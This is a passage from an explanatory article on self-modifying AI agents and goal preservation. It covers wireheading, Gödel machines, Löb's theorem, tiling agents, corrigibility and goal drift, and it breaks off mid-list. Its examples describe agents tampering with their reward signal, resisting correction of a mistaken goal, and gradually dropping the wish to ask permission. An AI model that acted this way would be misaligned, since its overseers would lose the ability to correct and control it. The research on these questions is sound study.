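Another participant argued on practical grounds that we should expect realistic agents, because people are roughly like this themselves and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. An agent on a two-day job, for example, needs to judge on the first day what will happen on the second. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that the argument is narrower than Omohundro's and Bostrom's, which they meant to apply even to an AI unlike any now known.

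### Wireheading

Researchers call an agent's tampering with the source of its own reward wireheading. The name goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Hibbard (2013) describes the experiment in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*: a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. According to Omohundro, rats with such wires refused food and sex and kept pressing.

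In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an artificial counterpart they named the delusion box, which lets an agent control its own observations. A reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to maximise a reward signal, has a utility function that depends only on its inputs. According to the LessWrong entry *Delusion box*, such an agent would therefore feed itself whatever input indicates the most reward, regardless of what happened in the outside world. Ring and Orseau compared it with agents that sought to reach a goal, to predict their observations or to gain knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as they wanted. It has no use for the box because it learns nothing new about the world from observations it produces itself.

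An agent that rewards itself can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive with its code intact. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn that the hedonistic agent, after rewriting itself, may care only about staying in operation to collect its points. They add that it may instead not mind if someone switches it off.

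The hedonistic chess agent and the agent with a delusion box fail similarly, in that both obtain a perfect score without doing the task. Everitt and colleagues distinguish them because the chess agent changes its utility function, while the agent with the delusion box changes the evidence that its utility function evaluates. The theorem on realistic agents covers only changes to the utility function. Suppose the chess agent's utility function adds up the results that the chess program reports, and the agent finds a way to make the program report a win every time. If tampering is worth 10 by the agent's current utility function and honest play is worth 6, a realistic agent would tamper without changing its goal.

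Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what people want to happen in the world, not by a number in the machine. A robot that wants to win games gains nothing by raising the counter that records its wins. The remedy depends on the agent having a sound idea of what a win is that doesn't rely on any report of one.

### Agents with no single standard

A utility function makes the argument precise, but an agent need not have one. Omohundro thought that advanced agents would come to act as if they had one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, and a rival could charge for each leg. He expected an AI that examined its own design to look for such weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploited them. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that does not expect to meet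 anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them.

In a sense, every agent also has a utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that, where self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for a utility function that awards 1 whenever the agent follows that policy. But such a function describes behaviour without explaining it, and it gives no reason to expect the agent to protect anything a person would recognise as a goal.

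In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) describes several alternatives to maximising. An agent short of time may take the first action that seems good enough, and a risk-averse agent may reject the action with the highest expected score. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that the agent either has or hasn't brought about, such as having enough paperclips. Once such an agent has enough paperclips and expects to keep them, it loses nothing by its present standard if its goal changes.

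Conflicting goals cause a different difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines it in the related argument that agents will avoid being switched off. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals, but whether it helps with all of them taken together depends on what the others are and how much weight each has. The same problem arises when an agent considers changing its goals. Suppose the firm's agent wants to make repairs quickly and to ask permission before doing anything risky. An edit that removed the wish to ask permission would serve the first goal but damage the second.

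Omohundro answered that an agent with several goals must weigh them against each other, and that a utility function records the weights. If the weights are fixed, the argument applies to the whole set of goals. It is weaker if the weights shift with the situation, because the agent might then approve an edit in one situation that it would have rejected in another.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that intelligent agents normally have no single utility function. It argues that evolved creatures such as humans lack one because an immense variety of separate mechanisms in the body stand in for evolutionary fitness. It predicts that truly intelligent AI will be similarly flexible, and adds that the texts used to train AI express a great diversity of human goals. The point about humans is persuasive, but the texts are weaker evidence, since a model that has learned about many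 goals may still pursue only a few. Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, also includes the messiness of human motives among four challenges to the theory.

### Goals whose terms change meaning

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still have to decide what the goal means after its understanding of the world changes. Bostrom mentioned this problem in a footnote, citing a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, who called it an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's inventory of the kinds of things that exist. If the agent adopts a new one, it may have to rewrite its goal in the new terms.

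Suppose the firm's agent has the final goal of keeping a backup of every file, and has always understood a backup to be a copy on a separate disk. The firm then moves to a storage system that splits each file into fragments across many disks and can rebuild any earlier version. No disk now holds a complete copy of any file. The agent might conclude that it has lost every backup and start making copies. It might instead conclude that any recoverable version is a backup, and that it has more backups than before. Both readings fit every file it handled before the move, so its old goal does not determine which one is faithful.

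The model of Everitt and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it defines utility over a fixed set of possible actions and observations, which the agent never has to redescribe. A real agent that keeps learning does not have this protection, and whoever chooses how to reinterpret its goal chooses part of its successor's goal. This may happen even with a simple goal. Dennis reports that the philosophers Steve Petersen and Wolfhart Totschnig think a superintelligent AI is unlikely to keep a rigid definition of a paperclip, and would redefine the term more generally, for example by what paperclips are for. Dennis shares the intuition but warns that being unable to imagine a superintelligence that keeps a rigid definition does not prove that none could exist.

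### Protection for mistaken goals

An agent would have the same reason to keep a bad goal as a good one. Bostrom argued separately that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, people cannot count on an agent to give up a mistaken goal as it becomes more capable. It would only get better at pursuing the goal and at noticing attempts to change it.

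Suppose the chess agent's owner realises that she should have asked for games her daughter could learn from. The agent would win only two games out of ten with a corrected utility function. Under its current utility function, accepting the correction is worth 2 and refusing it is worth 6, so a realistic agent would sacrifice up to four wins to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as a drawback of realistic agents. People would then have the most influence over an agent's goals before it could foresee and block corrections.

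Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. The first arises because designers may want an agent to update its utility function as it learns what people value. A realistic agent would have reason to make itself stop learning, because a version with an updated function would pursue something other than its present goal. Designers could try to avoid this with a fixed function that already tells the agent to act on whatever it discovers about people's wishes. The second problem arises because an agent may need to try unpromising actions now and then, in case its picture of the world is wrong. If those trials lower its expected score, it has a reason to remove the part of its program that makes it explore.

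Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out formal conditions for goals that make an agent corrigible. An agent that accepts changes to itself might still build a successor that refuses them. The paper therefore calls a goal recursively corrigible only if it is corrigible and every agent that the goal gives its holder a reason to create also has a recursively corrigible goal.

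An agent that does not mind having its goal changed might also have a reason to cause the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes testing for this by calculating the agent's best actions twice, the second time capping the value of any goal change at the value of keeping the current goal. If the best actions differ, the agent stood to gain by changing its own goal.

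## The view that each rewrite should be proved safe in advance

A realistic agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues keeps its goals because it predicts the effects of every rewrite perfectly. No real agent can do that, and one mistaken rewrite could spoil all the later ones. Some researchers therefore want an agent to prove that a rewrite is an improvement before making it. The best-known such design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the change is an improvement.

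### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. These proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. They cover six subjects:

- the hardware, meaning how each step of computation changes the machine's memory
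- rewards, including what each computation and each outward action costs
- the environment, meaning whatever the designers know about how the world responds to the machine, even if that is only a range of possibilities
- general mathematics, including arithmetic and probability theory
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function

The program can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself. The utility function is usually the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

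u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the full contents of the memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is again an average weighted by probability.

The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory currently contains, so an invalid step cannot get in. They can also write a candidate for the machine's next program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The machine runs the candidate only if the proof ends with a line of this form:

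u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine hands control to *switchprog*; otherwise it carries on as before. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finishes checking too late, it does not switch.

The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either one. In Schmidhuber's example, a change doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this speedup is worth the moment it takes to make the change, even without calculating the exact gain.

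### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it won't accept an improvement if searching further would lead to a better one. If the machine leaves its program alone, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of anything it would find later. Suppose one rewrite would bring a total reward of 110 but delete the proof searcher, while further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 120. The machine cannot correctly prove that 110 is more than 120, so it keeps searching.

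The theorem assumes that designers can state the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't contradict each other. Inconsistent axioms would let the machine prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite was useful. Consistent axioms can still be false. If the agent that looks after a small firm's computers had an axiom that disks never fail, it might correctly deduce that it should stop making backups. The proof would be valid, but the firm would lose its files when a disk failed. Like a realistic agent, a Gödel machine would keep a badly chosen utility function.

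"Optimal" also depends on what the machine can prove. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, since people could not do much without a proof either. That is doubtful, because engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them. Some later self-improving programs also test changes instead of proving their value.

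The time needed to find a proof is a more practical limit. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a probability it gives each one at the start. It is slower than the best program running alone by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. If the language has 50 instructions, all equally likely, a particular 20-instruction program has a probability of 1 in 50²⁰, so the factor is about 10³⁴. The machine may find a faster way to search, but it must first prove that the new way is better. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

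Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program, so a Gödel machine can still use proofs and reject the programs it cannot prove safe. For example, the firm's agent might consider a memory-search routine that first copies every standing instruction into its results and then looks for other notes. A short proof from the code can establish that this routine never omits a standing instruction. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

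### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber wrote that a proof of the inequality also shows that the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites are good, because the utility function counts all future reward. Having to account for later rewrites makes the proof harder to find. If the next version will also act on proofs, the machine may have to show that whatever that version proves will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when the machine can show this.

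Let T be a consistent proof system that includes arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed in T's own language, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can also prove φ itself. Someone who trusts an arithmetic textbook would accept "if the book proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ, including those the book never settles, but T cannot do the same for its own proofs.

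The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

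### Why an agent cannot approve a successor that relies on the same proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to agents that build other agents. They called an agent "tiling" if it will approve a very similar successor, which will approve another, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design for an agent that acts only on proofs does not tile, even though such an agent should be a good candidate.

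Suppose the firm's agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and also uses T. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if T proves "*b* is safe".
2. So for any action *b* that the successor takes, □(*b* is safe) holds.
3. So *b* is safe.

The last step requires □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe) for every action *b* the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that T already proves safe. If T could prove it for every action, T would also prove every action safe, including deleting every file the firm owns. The agent must therefore refuse a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

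The agent could avoid the problem by working out everything its successor will do and proving each action safe, but then it would already be as capable as the successor and would have little reason to build it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In their 2015 MIRI report, *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, they argue that an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, for example from the rule those successors follow. The usual theory of maximising expected utility does not describe how to do this. They study proof-based agents because these were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available, though they think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs.

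### An agent with ten levels of trust

A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. Löb's theorem does not stop T₁₀ from proving that T₉ is trustworthy, because the two are different systems.

An agent that starts with T₁₀ can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on until the tenth rewrite produces an agent that uses T₀. There is no level below T₀, so this agent cannot approve an eleventh rewrite by the same argument. It still works as well as before and can make changes whose effects it can check directly, but it can no longer build successors that rely on their own proofs.

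Every rewrite uses up a level, whether it redesigns the whole agent or corrects one line of the proof searcher. Each version also has a weaker theory than the one before, even if it is faster or better in other ways. For example, T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent, which T₉ itself cannot prove. Starting with more levels only delays running out. An agent with a million levels that rewrote itself once a second would use them all in less than twelve days.

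### Ways to keep the chain going

Herreshoff found an endless sequence of proof systems, each weaker than the one before, so every version of an agent has a weaker system to pass to its successor. But this design, known as Marcello's waterfall, has a different fault. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone should press a certain button one day. It can prove that its successor will make sure of this, so it leaves the button alone. Because the chain never ends, each successor can reason the same way about the next, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

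Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets all the versions use the same system. The system contains a symbol, κ, that stands for the number of levels left but has no fixed value. If the system proves a statement, an agent may accept that statement as true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no fixed value, the successor's rule is identical to its parent's, and the agent does not run out of levels.

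*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a workshop at MIRI, reports that parametric polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. So does a modified waterfall. Neither satisfied the participants, who described further things that an agent should be able to do:

- *Trust its own notes.* Suppose the firm's agent proves that a repair script is safe, writes this in an external file and deletes the proof. A week later it reads the note. It can conclude that it once proved the script safe, but by Löb's theorem it cannot conclude that the script is safe. 
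- *Trust a copy.* Suppose an identical agent at another office has spent all night on the same decision and chosen a repair. The firm's agent can prove that its twin acts only on proofs, but it still cannot adopt the repair without repeating the work. 
- *Trust itself to keep running.* An agent with a strict safety rule may want to shut itself down because it cannot prove that it will be safe tomorrow. A waterfall agent avoids this only by rewriting itself whenever it examines its own code.

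Parametric polymorphism lets an agent trust a copy's future decisions but not its present one. This solves the problem of continuing to run, but it does not let an agent copy its twin's choice. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "I proved that this is safe" as if it had the proof. This solves the problem of the notes, but not the problem of the twin or the original Löbian obstacle.

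One commenter thought an agent should not be able to copy its twin. If it could, someone might get the agent to take any action by telling it that it was about to take that action. The agent would reason that the action must be safe because it takes only safe actions. The summary's author replied by adding a condition that the twin must have worked out the decision for itself. The objection still matters because it shows that a system of trust needs to ensure that somebody has done the checking.

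### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem concerns statements that a system proves outright, so an agent might escape it by being slightly less than certain. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. If it gives a statement φ a probability between a and b, it can be certain of that fact:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

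For instance, the system may be certain that its probability for φ is between 0.699 and 0.701, but not that it is exactly 0.7. This imprecision is enough to avoid contradiction. But the paper proves only that such probabilities exist, and no practical computer could calculate them. According to the workshop summary, the approach has its own version of the procrastination paradox, and the participants did not know whether it overcame the Löbian obstacle.

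*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method that a computer can in principle carry out. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Such a trader can profit from any pattern it could detect that the prices miss, so over time the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

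Such an agent learns to trust arithmetic from experience. It becomes nearly certain that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day, but it never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length. It can also learn to trust a stronger system than its own in the same limited way, which would have helped the agent that was running out of levels.

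Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain how a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. A natural requirement would be:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

That is, if the agent learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it should give φ at least probability p now. But this requirement is too strong. Let φ be the statement "at noon tomorrow, the agent will give this statement a probability below 80%". If the agent learned that its probability at noon would be above 80%, it would know that φ was false, so it should not give φ a probability of at least 80% now. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the agent see its later probability only approximately, by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one. They proved that the requirement then holds in the long run, with an error that shrinks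 towards zero.

The result is good evidence that an agent can have well-founded trust in its own reasoning without proving that it is sound. But an agent cannot yet use the result to decide when to rewrite itself, because it concerns the later beliefs of the same reasoning process, which a rewrite may replace. The guarantee is also very weak for any particular day. According to *Logical Induction*, an agent would still count as a logical inductor if someone set all of its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. A single bad day would be enough for an irreversible rewrite. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions. LessWrong's list of work on tiling agents includes a 2018 attempt to close this gap, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

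### Recent work on tiling

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the problem, but studied agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not modify that version if given the chance.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. This removes one of Omohundro's exceptions, in which an agent rewrites its goals to make a threat of punishment believable. An updateless agent would carry out the threat anyway if committing to it in advance would have been worthwhile, so it would not need to rewrite its goals.

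In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues easily proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that outcomes depend only on its behavior. But an agent that has already planned everything does not have to rely on a later version's decisions, so the proof avoids the problem that the Vingean principle raises.

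In the other version, the agent chooses each response as the need arises, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. It would do better if it could rewrite itself to press green both times.

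Demski and colleagues proved that this agent does not prefer to modify itself either, but they had to assume that such coordination problems do not arise. They also assumed that each modification fixes the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications, which excludes most of what people mean by an agent rewriting its code. The agent must know how good its later choice will be, even if it does not know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

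*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be can be wrong by ε, then modifying itself can look at most ε better than the best alternative. The error does not grow as it passes through the proof, but an agent that kept making such errors might still modify itself for a bad reason. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent can never learn from experience all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, because some of them always lie in the future.

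### Guarantees weaker than proof

Another approach is to require a statistical guarantee that each new version can still learn. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that accepts any change it can prove will raise its immediate utility. They show that such changes can gradually destroy the agent's ability to learn from limited data.

Their theorem depends on a measure called the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "flag every file above a certain size" can flag or ignore any single file, but with two files of different sizes they cannot flag the smaller one and ignore the larger, so their VC dimension is one. Rules that also allow an upper limit on size have a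 VC dimension of two. A family with a very high VC dimension can fit almost any set of examples, so a good fit is weak evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

Let H stand for each family of rules that the agent could come to use through changes it would accept. Wang and colleagues proved that the agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if one finite number limits the VC dimension of all these families:

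sup VC(H) < ∞

The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to learn a nearly optimal rule, whatever their source. An agent loses this guarantee if its utility function rewards both a close fit to present data and extra capacity, and if it can always add more capacity. Each change then provably raises the agent's utility, and its capacity can grow without limit.

This result does not contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, because his inequality counts all future reward, not just the immediate gain. It shows that an agent can prove every step correctly and still ruin itself if its utility function leaves out something that matters later. But the result concerns the worst case, and an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well from the data it meets, as large neural networks often do.

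Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two gates. Designers set a limit K on capacity in advance, and the agent rejects any change that would exceed it. The new version must also make clearly fewer errors than the old one on a separate set of test examples:

new test error ≤ old test error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely gap between the test error and the true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement the designers want. Suppose the old version has a test error of 12%, and ε and τ are both 1%. The new version must then have a test error of 9% or less. Its true error is at most 10% and the old version's is at least 11%, so the true error has fallen by at least one percentage point. With high probability, every change the agent accepts lowers the true error by at least τ, even if the agent reuses the same test examples, as long as nobody used them to set K, ε or τ.

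In an experiment on changes to the family of rules, an agent with both gates accepted a few early changes and then stopped. Agents without the gates kept making changes, and their errors on new data increased as the agents became more complex. The result agrees with the theorem, but the experiment tested the rule only in a simple setting.

The rule would be hard to apply to a large model. It needs about (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² test examples, leaving aside a constant factor, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If K is 100, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, this is about a million examples. For one common kind of neural network, Wang and colleagues suggest a limit on K that grows slightly faster than the number of weights. With that limit, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would need more than 10¹⁶ examples. The guarantee also assumes that all examples come from one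 unchanging source, but a working agent may change the situations it later faces.

The same researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin, have since applied the idea to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They argue that testing an agent's current behaviour is not enough, because the agent may later change how it learns. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still take in corrections after any series of changes that its controls permit. A limited number of corrections must be enough to change its behaviour in general, not only in the cases people corrected.

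Suppose the firm's engineer corrects the agent twenty times for deleting files without permission. An agent with a lot of spare capacity might memorise those twenty files and go on deleting others. Another agent might have reduced the weight it gives to corrections, even without intending to resist them, while still learning from success at its tasks. It would look as competent as before, so the engineer might discover the problem only when a correction failed.

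Wang and colleagues support the argument with a small artificial experiment, in which an agent's visible performance hardly changed while corrections had less and less effect. They also cite evidence that ordinary neural networks can lose the ability to learn during long training. They suggest reserving some of each new version's capacity for future corrections, and testing the version by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. This test is much easier than proving a rewrite safe, but it covers only the version tested. Showing that an agent is teachable in their sense would require establishing the same for every version it could turn itself into.

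## The view that an agent has reason to refuse its own improvement

An agent that cannot prove a rewrite safe can instead leave itself unchanged. Writers on AI risk mostly expect it to rewrite itself anyway. According to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that an AI would have reason not to improve itself. People have reason to fear an AI far more capable than themselves because nobody knows how to align it (make sure it has the goals its makers intend). An AI considering whether to make a more capable version of itself faces the same problem, so it should hold back too. When Salib describes the AI as afraid, he means only that it would act as if it were.

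Salib first circulated the paper in May 2023. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post from the same spring, makes much the same argument. Salib also credits an earlier paper by the economist Joshua Gans, which relied on stronger assumptions. In Gans's model, an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and it could not align them.

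### How a successor could turn against its original

Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the computers that the first one runs on. Giving the new AI a copy of the original goal might not prevent this conflict. Designers usually reward a system for what it does itself, so its goal may amount to "make as many paperclips as I can". A new AI with that goal would try to make the paperclips itself and would compete with the original for metal.

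The agent could instead edit itself in place and train the new version with the same reward. Salib thinks this could fail too, because a system may learn a goal that only correlated with reward during training, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

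The paperclip AI might likewise have come to value bending metal, because bending made paperclips in training. If further training taught a new version that casting is more efficient, the new version would make more paperclips, but the old version would count it as a failure. The old version also could not copy its goal of bending metal into the new one, because that goal is somewhere in billions of weights that the agent cannot read, rather than in a separate file.

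Salib expects training to usually produce such mismatches. Many different goals fit the same record of rewards, and concrete goals such as bending metal are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Developers also discard systems that openly pursue the reward signal itself.

### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an agent refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognize the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version with its current goals.

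| Order in which the abilities arise | What the agent does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align the next version | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align the next version | Low |
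| See the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks it by far most likely that an agent will first become able to see the danger of improving itself, then to make the improvement, and last to align the result. To see the danger, an agent must know that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it needs that same knowledge and also expertise in AI research. Alignment should be harder still, since most ways of building a capable AI do not produce an aligned one. Human abilities fit this order. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI may be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

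He therefore predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AIs, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. He thought there would be some good news even if AIs gained abilities in a more alarming order. If they usually learned to align successors before they learned to improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than it looks, and people would probably solve it soon.

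The order is less secure than Salib suggests, because understanding a danger does not guarantee acting on it. As he notes, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building more capable systems. A program might also find improvements by trial and error without being aware that it has goals. Salib calls such systems a serious danger but does not count them as self-improving, because people would be using them as tools.

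The argument gives an agent a decisive reason to refuse only under these conditions:

- It judges the future by its present goals.
- The change it is considering could alter those goals.
- It can see this danger by the time it can make the change.
- It cannot align the new version well enough to make the change worth the risk.

For self-improvement to be unlikely overall, the agent must also be able to refuse, and nobody else must make the change in its place.

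### Losing a goal in small steps

An agent that would refuse one large change to its goals may accept many small ones. The pill in Yudkowsky's example would make a peaceful person enjoy murder. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the writer Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would behave much as before and could give the money to charity.

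Suppose Gandhi would at first accept only five such pills. After taking them, he is 95% as reluctant as he was originally, and he does not mind falling to 90%. If he is always willing to lose another five points, he has no reluctance left after a hundred pills. Alexander's general point is that a slope is slippery when each change also alters someone's willingness to resist the next one.

The agent that looks after a small firm's computers could slide in the same way. It asks before a risky repair because waiting is worth 6 to it, while going ahead is worth only 5, given an even chance of keeping the backups (worth 10) or losing them (worth 0). Suppose it adopts a faster planning routine that, as a side effect, raises the value it places on losing the backups from 0 to 1. Going ahead is now worth 5.5, so the agent still asks, and anyone watching its decisions about such repairs would see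 nothing unusual. A second such change makes the two options equal, and a third makes going ahead worth 6.5, so the agent stops asking.

Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a line that someone chooses in advance and commits to defending. Gandhi could give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. He has to arrange this before he takes the first, because once he is down to 95% he would like to move the fence to 90%. For an AI, a fence might be a record of its original standards that later versions cannot edit. Each new version would have to match that record, because comparing it only with the previous version would miss a gradual change.

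A realistic agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues would foresee the whole series of pills before taking the first, and would refuse the first if it could not stop later. The slippery slope is a danger to agents that look only one step ahead.

### Losing a goal by accident

An agent may also change its goals by mistake. Suppose each rewrite keeps them with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive drops below one half at the 69th rewrite and is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after a hundred. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving all hundred, each rewrite would have to keep them with probability 0.9999.

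Error correction can greatly improve these odds. Suppose the agent tests each new version before running it, discards those that fail, and catches nine bad rewrites in ten. The chance of losing its goals falls to 0.001 per rewrite, and the probability that they survive a hundred rewrites is about 0.90. Three tests of this quality with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only one bad rewrite in a thousand, raising that probability to about 0.999. If all three miss the same bad rewrites, it stays at 0.90. This could easily happen if the agent wrote all three tests while misunderstanding its own goals.

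An agent's goals can be more likely to survive many rewrites if errors in the rewrites are correlated. Suppose there is a 0.99 chance that its method of rewriting always preserves its goals and a 0.01 chance that it never does. The goals then survive a hundred rewrites with probability 0.99, the same as for a single rewrite.

Goals may also shift gradually. A hundred shifts of one unit, each equally likely to go either way, typically leave a goal about ten units from where it began, while a hundred shifts in the same direction leave it a hundred units away. If the agent removes a tenth of the accumulated drift before each rewrite, the typical distance settles at about 2.3 units for random shifts and never exceeds ten for shifts in the same direction. This correction requires an accurate record of the original goal.

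The 0.99 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for a capable agent. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have observed shifts over short sequences of updates but do not yet know what happens over long ones.

### Which imperfections grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out which kinds of error can build up. They started from the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which a perfectly rational agent of the realistic kind never makes itself worse, and gave the agent four imperfections:

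- *Poor choices.* The agent's decisions may cost it up to ε in expected total utility.
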